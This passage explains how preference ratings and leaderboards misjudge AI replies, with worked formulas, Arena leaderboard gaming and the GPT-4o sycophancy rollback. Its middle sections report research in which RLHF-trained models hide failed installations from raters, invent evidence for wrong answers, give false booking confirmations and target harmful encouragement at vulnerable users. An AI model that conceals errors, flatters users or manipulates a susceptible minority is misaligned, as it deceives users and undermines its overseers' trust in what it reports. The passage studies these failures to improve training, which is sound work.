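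σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If each rater's error has variance σ² and any two raters' errors have correlation ρ, the average of n raters has error variance σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]. When ρ is 0, this equals σ²/n, which approaches 0 as raters are added. When ρ is positive, it never falls below ρσ², however many raters there are. Dividing 1 by the expression in brackets gives the number of independent raters whose average would be equally precise.

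| Raters | Worth this many independent raters if ρ = 0.05 | Worth this many if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 |

When raters' errors correlate at 0.2, averaging a thousand raters reduces error about as much as averaging five independent ones. Ten raters whose errors correlate at 0.05 do better. A developer could therefore gain more from recruiting people who make different mistakes than from recruiting another thousand of the same kind.

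The formula covers errors that push scores up on some replies and down on others, but not a constant bias. If every rater scores warm replies one point too high, the average for those replies is also one point too high, however many raters there are. The expected squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance, and adding raters reduces only the variance. OpenAI's A/B tests of GPT-4o compared versions of the model on real users. The results pooled many people's reactions and still favoured the update that OpenAI had to withdraw in April 2025.

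Developers cannot measure the correlation or the bias from the ratings alone. Somebody has to find out what happened after the advice.

### How a vote hides a large loss

A majority can vote for a reply that does harm overall, even if every rater foresees exactly how it will affect them. Suppose a soothing answer leaves 90% of people better off than a plain one by 1 unit, and leaves the other 10% worse off by 20 units. If everyone votes for the answer that is better for them, the soothing one gets 90% of the vote, though its average effect is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20, or −1.1 units.

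A reward model learns only from the votes. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 90% chance of winning means that 1/(1 + exp(−d)) = 0.9, where d is the difference between the two scores. This gives d = ln 9, or about 2.2, so training would push the chatbot strongly towards the soothing answer. If the unlucky 10% lost only 2 units each, the average effect would be a gain of 0.7, and the soothing answer would be the better one on average. But the votes and the fitted difference of 2.2 would be the same, because the difference depends only on how the vote split, not on how much anyone stood to gain or lose.

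The example generously assumes that the people who will lose 20 units know this when they vote. If they don't, everyone votes for the soothing answer.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat this as one case of hidden context, their term for any information that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model never receives. Examples are the rater's identity, mood or instructions.

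The paper's main example is a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US programme that helps students from low-income families pay for college. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This makes the answers slightly better for most students and much worse for the few who need the money. The reward model is trained only on questions, answers and choices, which don't record that the minority who wanted the information were poor.

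Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted in the usual way ranks answers by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the other answers. With two answers, this amounts to a majority vote, but with three or more it can give a different result.

For example, suppose 60% of raters rank a soothing answer first, a balanced one second and a blunt one last. The other 40% rank the balanced answer first, the blunt one second and the soothing one last. The soothing answer beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. The balanced answer beats the soothing one 40% of the time and the blunt one every time, so its average is 70%. The balanced answer gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer the soothing one. If developers left the blunt answer out of the data, the soothing one would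 come first.

In this case, the Borda count partly reflects how strongly people feel, because 40% of the raters put the soothing answer last, but it does not do so reliably. The paper proves that no method can always identify the answer with the highest average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The soothing and plain answers above show why, since the votes are the same whether the loss is 2 or 20, but the better answer changes.

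Pooling works when the hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, as a rater's passing mood might. The fitted ranking then matches the ranking by average benefit. The two rankings can differ when the hidden fact matters far more for one answer than for another, as family income does for advice about grants.

Developers could ask people how much they would gain or lose. Averaging their answers would restore the information about the Pell Grant, but raters would have to foresee the amounts. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. People might exaggerate to get their way, although the Borda count can reward misreporting too.

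Their own remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. A wide range means some hidden fact probably affects how people judge the answer. They tested this on Anthropic's comparisons, half of which reward helpful answers and half harmless ones, without labels showing which were which. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. When the researchers judged each answer by the bottom of its range, one version of the new model ranked the harmful answer higher for 13.4%. Its accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

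This worked because the raters' choices about the harmful answers differed between the two halves of the data. If all the raters had overlooked the same consequence, their choices would have matched, and nothing in the data would have led the model to give a wide range.

### Public leaderboards

In June 2026, Arena, the public voting site formerly called LMArena, reported over 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. Visitors compare answers from two models and learn which models wrote them only after voting, according to Arena's *How It Works*. Arena pools the votes by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to them, which gives a score to each model rather than to each answer.

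With so many votes, random error is small. The Chinese technology site IT Home (2026) published the scores for 16–22 November in *AI大模型周榜*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points, and the tenth model had 1501. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 26-point lead means winning about 54 votes in 100. The margins of error in the top ten ranged from 3 to 10 points, so LMArena gives each model a range of possible ranks as well as a rank. By its rule, Claude Fable 5.2, seventh with 1503 points from 5,216 votes, could have been as high as third.

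Claude Opus 4.6, which joined the leaderboard in February 2026, also had 1503 points. Yet on Arena's leaderboard for agents, Fable 5.2 was first by a wide margin. Either the newer model's extra ability makes little difference to the questions visitors ask in a chat, or visitors cannot see the difference in the answers. More votes would make the estimate of the gap between the two scores more precise, but would not show which explanation is correct.

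Companies have also been able to benefit from the random error that remains. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million comparisons and found that a few companies could test several unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

To measure the benefit of this, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The margins of error were about 20 points each, so the gap was probably luck, but a company that could choose would publish 1069. The best of 27 identical models with such margins would score, on average, about 20 points above its true level. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. The paper is less clear about the gain in its simulation,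 giving about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for twenty in another. Several of its authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

Besides picking a lucky score, developers can train a model to suit what the voters have in common. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks.

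Meta made the version of Llama 4 that came second on LMArena's leaderboard to suit the voters, and released a different version to the public. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving this entry, and many of the model's answers were long, chatty and full of emojis. TechCrunch reported that the released version came 32nd when LMArena added it to the leaderboard.

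The voters were not necessarily mistaken, since they may have enjoyed the winning answers more. But anyone who chose Llama 4 because of its rank got a different model from the one the voters had rated, and the rank did not measure whether the answers were more useful.

Arena's rules, updated in April 2026, still allow companies to test several unreleased versions of a model, but the leaderboard lists only models that the public can use or will be able to use within two weeks. A score from secret testing stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released model. These new votes dilute a lucky score, but they don't lower a score that is high because voters like the model's manner, since voters will like it just as much after release.

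### Correcting the votes

Arena tries to remove some shared biases statistically. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the leaderboard, introduced "style control", which adds terms to the Bradley–Terry formula for differences in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists. If voters tend to choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers, the length term accounts for that preference, so it no longer raises the scores of models that write longer answers. On difficult prompts, style control moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to a tie for first place and Llama 3.1 405B up to third.

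The correction can go too far, since some answers are long because they cover more. The correction may also suit only some kinds of questions. Arena stopped applying style control by default on its web search leaderboard in late August 2025, about three weeks after the leaderboard opened, because it had noticed that style affected votes there differently.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes two more biases, which Arena found in May 2026 in votes on a new kind of comparison inserted into ordinary chats. Visitors favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term to correct for each bias. It also discards votes from people whose voting patterns look arbitrary. But it can add terms only for biases it has thought of and can measure. All these corrections would not remove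 a bias towards answers that flatter the user, which has nothing to do with length or position.

Factual errors needed a separate check. In July 2026, Arena reported that AI agents with web search had checked over two million claims from its conversations and found nearly nine in ten to be true. Across models, factual accuracy correlated positively but only weakly with the votes, and Arena calls the two "largely orthogonal". For instance, people generally preferred Anthropic's models, although OpenAI's newest were generally more accurate. Visitors can now switch to a ranking in which accuracy counts for 25%.

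Part of the reason may be that the leading models make similar numbers of mistakes, so there is little difference for voters to notice. Still, voters could have looked these facts up when they voted. The later effects of advice are harder to see, and Arena's check omits them because it covers only claims that a web search can verify.

Since June 2026, Arena has ranked agents partly by what users do, such as downloading a file, asking for another attempt or objecting to the result. These actions follow from the agent's work, so they are better evidence of its consequences than votes are, though a user may download a file with a hidden error. In July, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the company also began to rank some models with reward models trained on millions of its users' votes. This is faster than waiting for people to vote, but any preference that the voters share will carry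 over into the reward models.

### What crowds predict well

A crowd's pooled guess can be accurate when its members' errors differ. At a livestock fair in Plymouth in 1906, 787 people guessed how much an ox would weigh after a butcher prepared it for sale. The statistician Francis Galton found that the middle guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. The visitors could all see the ox, many of them knew about cattle, and about as many guessed too high as too low.

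Groups of volunteers have also predicted world events well. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, pooled probability estimates from thousands of volunteers, giving more weight to people with better records. It also moved the pooled probability further from 50%, on the grounds that each person had only part of the evidence.

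Those volunteers answered questions with a definite result and a deadline. They could look things up, revise their forecasts and see their scores. Annotators who compare two drafts rarely learn what happened afterwards, so nobody can tell whose ratings deserve more weight. They also all read the same text, so pooling their ratings adds little evidence that each of them didn't already have. Three relatives who each know something different about the brother could well forecast better than a thousand annotators.

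Sometimes a few members of a crowd know better than the majority but are outvoted. Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published a method for such cases in *Nature* in 2017. Each person gives their own answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The method then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people gave than the group had predicted.

The best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and they expect others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect most others to get it wrong. "No" therefore gets more votes than the group predicted, so the method chooses it. Across questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the method made about a fifth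 fewer errors than a majority vote.

Raters might be asked which reply would leave the student who dreads his talk less afraid by the end of term. Suppose that 70 of 100 raters choose the comforting reply, which excuses him from going, and predict on average that 80% of raters will agree. The other 30 know that avoidance prolongs fear, so they choose the reply that encourages him to go, but they predict that 75% will choose the comforting one. The average prediction for the comforting reply is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 75, or 78.5%. Only 70% choose it, so the method picks the reply that encourages him to go.

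This method works only if the question has a correct answer, people report honestly, and some of them know the answer and realise that most others do not. It would not work for "Which reply do you prefer?", because being more common than expected does not make a preference more correct. The method can also fail when a mistaken minority is larger than the majority expects. And if none of the raters knows what the brother told his family, their predictions about one another cannot reveal it.

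## What does a model learn from ratings that miss the consequences?

Suppose annotators slightly prefer drafts that assure the sister her brother will be glad to hear from her. RLHF can amplify this preference even if it looks like a minor bias in the dataset, because training repeatedly makes high-scoring answers more likely. It reinforces an answer that raters misjudged just as much as one that deserved its rating.

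### How a small error grows

Suppose 5% of a model's answers contain such an assurance before training, so a developer who read 20 answers would find it in about one. Suppose also that the reward model scores these answers one point higher than otherwise equal answers, which means that 73 raters in 100 prefer them. In the standard mathematical description of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(βr), where r is its score and β is the strength of the optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. With β = 1, the share of answers with the assurance rises from 5% to 0.05e / (0.05e + 0.95), or 12.5%. With β = 3 it rises to 51%, and with β = 5 to 89%.

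Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* when training on ratings makes a trait more common. Under weak optimisation, the trait becomes more common if answers that have it score higher on average than answers that lack it. Under strong optimisation, a few answers with extremely high scores can determine whether it does. If the original model almost never shows the trait, training has little to amplify.

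The same process can therefore reduce sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's first reply. They had public reward models score 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the reward models picked the best of several new replies, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others.

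These questions had known answers, so accurate replies had a chance to score well. If no rater could tell how the brother would react, little in the scores offsets the appeal of a confident assurance.

Researchers call the general problem over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured it by using a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters. The researchers trained a second reward model on the first one's choices. As they optimised a language model against the second reward model, the gold-standard score rose at first and later fell. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a curve of the same form fits methods that train no separate reward model.

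More data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with up to 300,000 comparisons and found that the possible improvement grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, provided the developers also let the model move far enough from its starting point. At that rate, a developer with 10,000 comparisons would need about 10,000 trillion to double the possible improvement.

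All three studies examine how a reward model differs from the judge it imitates. Even a reward model that imitated human raters perfectly would reproduce their mistakes about consequences.

### When the AI controls what the rater sees

The robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball fooled raters because they saw it from a single camera angle. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what RLHF teaches a model when raters see only part of what happens. In one of their examples, an agent has to install two programs on a user's computer, and the rater sees only a log.

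In a simple numerical version of the example, the first program installs successfully, which earns 1 point. The second installs half the time, and the agent gains 10 points if it works and loses 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, which subtracts another point if the installation fails, because the user then has a broken program and no warning.

When the agent hides a failure, the log mentions only the first program. The rater thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent stopped after that program, which would be worth 1 point, and a 50% chance that it hid a failure, which would be worth −5. The rater therefore values the log at the average, −2.

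| | Value if the second program works | Real value if it fails | Value to the rater if it fails | Real average | Average to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent shows errors | 11 | −4 | −4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Agent hides errors | 11 | −5 | −2 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

RLHF learns from the last column, so it trains the agent to hide errors, even though showing them is better for the user. The rater already puts the chance of a concealed failure at 50%, so they are not especially gullible, but that estimate would have to exceed 83% before RLHF favoured the honest log.

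Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, though their definition does not require the AI to intend anything. It applies when the trained policy, meaning the AI's way of choosing actions, looks better to the rater than the best policy does, and the rater also overestimates its results by more on average. Here the rater overestimates each hidden failure by 3 points, and half the attempts fail, so the average overestimate is 1.5 points, compared with zero when the agent shows errors.

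The other failure the paper describes is overjustification, in which the AI gives up real value to keep the rater from underestimating it. In a second example, an agent installs a program without leaving a message, and a suspicious rater assumes that it skipped the job. RLHF then favours a long, detailed log, which the user would rather not have. The paper compares this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

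Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF selects a policy that is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not look best to the rater, then the selected policy must show at least one of the two failures. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, perfect training, and a fixed relation between what happens and what the rater sees. It also assumes that the rater weighs the possible explanations of a log and tends to choose the option with the higher expected value. Real people are less consistent, and Lang and colleagues consider this last assumption optimistic.

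The rater in the proof doesn't know the agent's policy. A rater who knew it and reasoned perfectly would recognise that a log without a second message always meant a hidden failure, and the gap between the last two columns would disappear. In practice, nobody has that knowledge while the agent is still learning. Lang and colleagues also tried building the rater's beliefs into the learning algorithm. This produced the best policy in three of four small simulations. In the fourth, the rater's choices did not contain enough information to identify the best policy.

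### Wrong answers that people accept

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested the effect on real people. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers, and ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

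| Task and reward used in training | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, reward model trained on verdicts about similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, overall approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs hardly changed. Evaluators still used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so less effort does not explain the rise. The trained model supported its wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and contradicted itself less often. Its programs became harder to read, and faulty ones passed the evaluators' own tests more often.

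Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for real correctness. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the problem came from the reward, not the training method.

With more time, the evaluators could have found the right answers, because everything they needed was in the passage or the program. The experiment therefore tests how well people check answers rather than how well they foresee consequences. Its models are also far weaker than current ones, and the reward for programs only imitated human judgement. Later results from Shapira and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on the questions, since optimisation made their model more truthful on questions where the reward model favoured corrections.

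### Harm to a small minority

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The conversations covered emotional problems, bookings, risky decisions and politics. The main model had already undergone safety training and behaved well at first in most settings. Within a few rounds of training, it encouraged users' harmful wishes and told users that a booking had succeeded when, unseen by them, it had failed.

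In one experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from the information it had about them, and gave them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This would barely change the average rating. If those users went from giving a thumbs-up half the time to giving one every time, the overall thumbs-up rate would rise by one percentage point.

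Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change either, and they showed none when only 2% of users were susceptible. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the test scores but removed little of the harm. Having another AI model filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, however, the trained model stopped giving false confirmations and began talking users out of booking.

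Language models played the users, and the researchers decided what susceptible users would reward, so the experiment cannot show how many real people would behave like this. Paid annotators are also less exposed to this kind of targeting than users who rate their own conversations, because those conversations contain the user's worries and opinions, while a model usually has no information about the annotators who will rate its answers.

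### ChatGPT's update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew from ChatGPT in April 2025 added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and brought in newer data. OpenAI had tested each change separately and judged it beneficial.

The combined update did well in both automated tests and A/B tests. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It chose the favourable test results over the testers' unease and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

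The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said the thumbs ratings probably added to the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company did not publish a test of the thumbs reward on its own, so outsiders cannot tell how much it contributed. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the thumbs ratings, and that this model was too easy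 to over-optimise.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks may not be equally informative. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and Lambert wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up at all.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models also become more sycophantic when the person who asked the question rates the answers, because people who hold a false belief tend to prefer answers consistent with it. Lambert quotes John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, who suspects the same and calls the question understudied. An annotator who does not share the user's belief has less reason to reward agreement with it, but may still choose the more supportive answer out of kindness.

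After the episode, OpenAI said it would block releases over behaviour and personality problems, even when A/B tests look good. It also began to add tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to let interested users try some updates early and give direct feedback. These measures reduce the influence of ratings on what OpenAI releases, but the company did not announce that it would stop using ratings in training.

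### Flattery that comes from elsewhere

Much of a model's sycophancy can arise before the preference training that many researchers have blamed for it. After the initial training on text, developers usually fine-tune a model on examples of good answers before they use any preference feedback. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models whose developers had published a version from each stage. In one test, a user stated an opinion and the researchers measured the percentage of cases in which the model took the same side.

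| Model | After initial training | After example answers | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Yang and colleagues ran two further tests, for nine comparisons in all. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of them, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest late increase in the table came in OLMo 3's final stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check. So a model can still become more sycophantic when automatic checks replace human ratings.

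This does not completely rule out an effect of the ratings. In all three models, the preferred answers in the preference data scored higher than the rejected ones on the researchers' internal measure of sycophancy. Many of the example answers also came from larger AI models that had already been through preference training. These models may have passed on what earlier raters liked, though Yang and colleagues could not trace this influence.

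*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two behaviours. If a question includes somebody's claim about the answer, even models that have had only their initial training shift towards it, and they shift further when the claim comes from a professor than when it comes from an unreliable source. But these early models mostly keep an answer they have already given when the user merely objects. Every later version the researchers tested changed its answer more often in response to an objection.

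Yang and colleagues found that the earliest models did give way under pressure, more often than the versions fine-tuned on examples. But their simulated users argued at length and cited evidence, while those in Yao and colleagues' study only said that the answer seemed wrong. The two studies may therefore have measured different weaknesses.

Developers can also cause sycophancy by training a model to have a pleasant manner. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models trained to be warm gave more wrong answers, and that the increase was larger when users stated their own beliefs.

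If a model flatters people before anyone rates its answers, the ratings would have to train the flattery out. That is unlikely when raters enjoy it and cannot see what it leads to. The Anthropic reward model that Sharma and colleagues tested neither favoured disempowering answers nor filtered them out.

### How much ratings still count

AI models now learn from automatic checks, experts and other models that judge by written principles, as well as from lay ratings. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI says its rewards depend on factors including whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with its published principles, and whether users like them.

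Developers of the leading commercial models have not published how much of their training data is example answers and how much is preference comparisons. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* reports, for example, that Anthropic has not disclosed the training data or methods of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Clear figures are available only for open models. Yang and colleagues estimate that SmolLM3 was trained on about 43 times as many example answers as preference comparisons, OLMo 3 on about 17 times as many, and Tülu 3 on about 7 times as many.

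Such ratios are a poor guide to how much the data influences a model. Preference training comes late, when a modest amount of data can still change how a model responds. The thumbs ratings were only one of several rewards in the GPT-4o update. Lambert argues that preference tuning remains central to current models.

Lay preferences also matter outside training, through A/B tests and public leaderboards. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's training and safety, still has a section on crowd workers.

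Relying less on lay raters would help most where the alternative adds facts that the raters lack, as a program that runs the code does. An AI judge with a list of principles can penalise an unfounded assurance, which is an improvement, but it works from the same draft as the annotator and has no more information about the brother.

Some developers report that sycophancy has fallen. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes it as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. The same tests found slightly more "wet blanket" answers, which discourage, dismiss or moralise too much. Sonnet 5 also said much more often than earlier models that it might be in a test. This makes test results harder to trust, although Anthropic has so far found only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

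These tests compare one company's models with each other, and they measure conversational style. A chatbot that agrees with users less often may still recommend the wrong draft, so the sister could get a frank opinion of both drafts and still send A.

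## Does it help to show raters the outcome before they judge?

If raters misjudge replies because they cannot foresee the consequences, a developer could show them the consequences before asking for a rating. Waiting for real consequences takes time, and it would be wrong to let people act on bad advice just to collect training data. Liang and colleagues therefore have an AI model simulate the consequences. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the rater sees the conversation, what the user did next and how it turned out before saying which reply was better.

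### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues define a user's utility as the total benefit that the user gets after the conversation, with later benefits counting for less than earlier ones. Nobody knows this total when the conversation ends, so somebody has to estimate it. The estimate can take two forms:

Foresight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from b(s | z)

Hindsight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from P(s | w)

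Here s is the state of the world, such as whether a television has the screen a customer wants, and z is the user's state of mind after the conversation. U(s, z) is the utility the user will get in that state, given what they now believe and will therefore do. E is the average over the possible states. The two values differ only in where the probabilities come from. The foresight value uses b, the user's beliefs, which the chatbot has just influenced. The hindsight value uses P, a simulator's estimate based on its own information, w, and the simulator does not need access to the conversation.

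The user's state of mind appears in both formulas because it affects what the user does. In the simulation, a customer who believes a false claim still buys the television, but the belief does not make the television any better.

To collect one comparison for a shopping chatbot, the researchers sample a product, three options with prices and features, and one feature the customer insists on. Only the chatbot can see the features. A customer consults the chatbots of two stores and decides which option, if any, to buy at each one. The simulator then reveals the consequence, usually whether the purchased item has the required feature. Knowing this, the rater compares the two stores, and the researchers use the rater's choice in training like any other preference. Liang and colleagues call it partial hindsight when the rater learns only about the item the customer bought, and oracle hindsight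 when the rater learns about every option.

### A television for $1,010

In one of their examples, a customer needs an 8K television and wants the cheapest one. Television A costs $1,860 and C costs $1,438, and both are 8K. B costs $1,010, but its listing does not give the resolution.

The paper assigns a utility of 0 to buying nothing and −1 to buying an unsuitable item. For a suitable item, the utility is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the customer paid. If only A and C are 8K, the utility is 1 for C, 0.77 (1,438/1,860) for A, and −1 for B.

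A chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that B was 8K, and the customer bought it. One trained with hindsight recommended C. By the paper's rule, both customers would expect a utility of 1 as they left the store. A rater comparing the conversations might well prefer the first, because B seems to offer the same thing for $428 less.

Suppose a simulator estimates a 30% chance that B is 8K. The hindsight value of buying B is then 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1), or −0.4. The value of buying C is 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 1, or 0.91, because C would be a slightly poor bargain if B turned out to be suitable. Now suppose the simulator is badly wrong and estimates 60%. The value of buying B rises to 0.2 and the value of buying C falls to 0.82, so buying C is still better. B would look better only if the simulator's estimate were above 87%.

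An imperfect simulator can therefore still rank the advice correctly. More importantly, the chatbot can push a trusting customer's estimate to 100% with one sentence, but it cannot change the simulator's estimate by praising B. Liang and colleagues conclude that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the forecast. The simulator's own errors can still do harm, because if it overrates one brand of television, the chatbot will learn to recommend that brand.

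### What changed in training

Liang and colleagues trained small open models from Meta on 10,000 comparisons for each kind of advice. Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model, was used as both the customer and the simulator, so no person supplied the training feedback. The table shows the results for the shopping version of Llama-2-7b. Ratings and utility are both on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction rating | Utility |
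|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Since no purchase can score below −1, an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something unsuitable, yet they were almost perfectly satisfied. Hindsight made the average utility positive, even when the simulator was as weak as the chatbot. The researchers found the same contrast when they trained chatbots to recommend restaurants and online courses.

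Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. Llama-3-8b averaged 0.44 on a set of tests for made-up facts before this training, 0.43 after training on the shopping task with immediate feedback, and 0.50 after training on it with hindsight. The effect on a test of sycophancy was much smaller.

The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8b with 200 people, half using each. Participants received a requirement, questioned the chatbot about the products and decided whether to buy one. They rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could also return the item, which gave a measure of regret.

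| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that tested the two chatbots on immediate satisfaction would have found almost no difference between them. People's first ratings correlated with utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but not significantly for the other. So their immediate judgement was somewhat useful when the chatbot was mostly truthful, but told the company little when training had taught the chatbot to make claims people could not check.

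These results are strong, but the task suits the method unusually well. Each customer had one absolute requirement, and the outcome was known within minutes. A table of features showed whether the product met that requirement, but no such table exists for most advice.

The AI customer is also less certain to judge as people do. Liang and colleagues checked this on ten scenarios, with 30 people choosing between two stores in each. The AI's preference matched the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. But an AI that agreed with the majority only three times in four would still match it in all ten scenarios about 6% of the time. The check also tested which store people preferred, and that may be easier to imitate than how they feel about a quarrel with a brother.

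### Good decisions with bad luck

Showing people an outcome can also make their judgement worse. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to go ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with heart trouble. The operation would relieve the man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had the same information in both versions.

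The decision was reasonable either way. Even if only survivors reach 70, the operation gives the man an average of 13.8 more years (0.92 × 15), compared with 10 without it. Baron and Hershey call the difference in ratings outcome bias.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. Most participants thought the outcome should count, but the bias appeared even among the 44 who said it should not.

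This unfairness is less serious for training than it sounds, because a model learns from thousands of cases, whereas a doctor who loses one patient may face a lawsuit over a sound decision. If 92% of the simulated patients survive, the average rating of the operation in Aiyer and colleagues' figures is 0.92 × 1.81 + 0.08 × 0.45, or 1.70, which is only slightly below the 1.81 for a success. If 40% of the patients died because the simulator was faulty, the average would fall to 1.27. How often bad outcomes occur in the simulation matters more here than the unfairness of each rating.

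Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can be good evidence. An outcome can reveal something the decision-maker knew and the judge did not, such as a chatbot having seen that a listing gave no resolution. Outcomes can also teach people how likely an event is in a series of similar decisions, just as drawing cards from an unknown deck shows how many are red. But simulated outcomes depend on the simulator's assumptions, so even a thousand simulated brothers who reply warmly show only what the simulator assumes about brothers.

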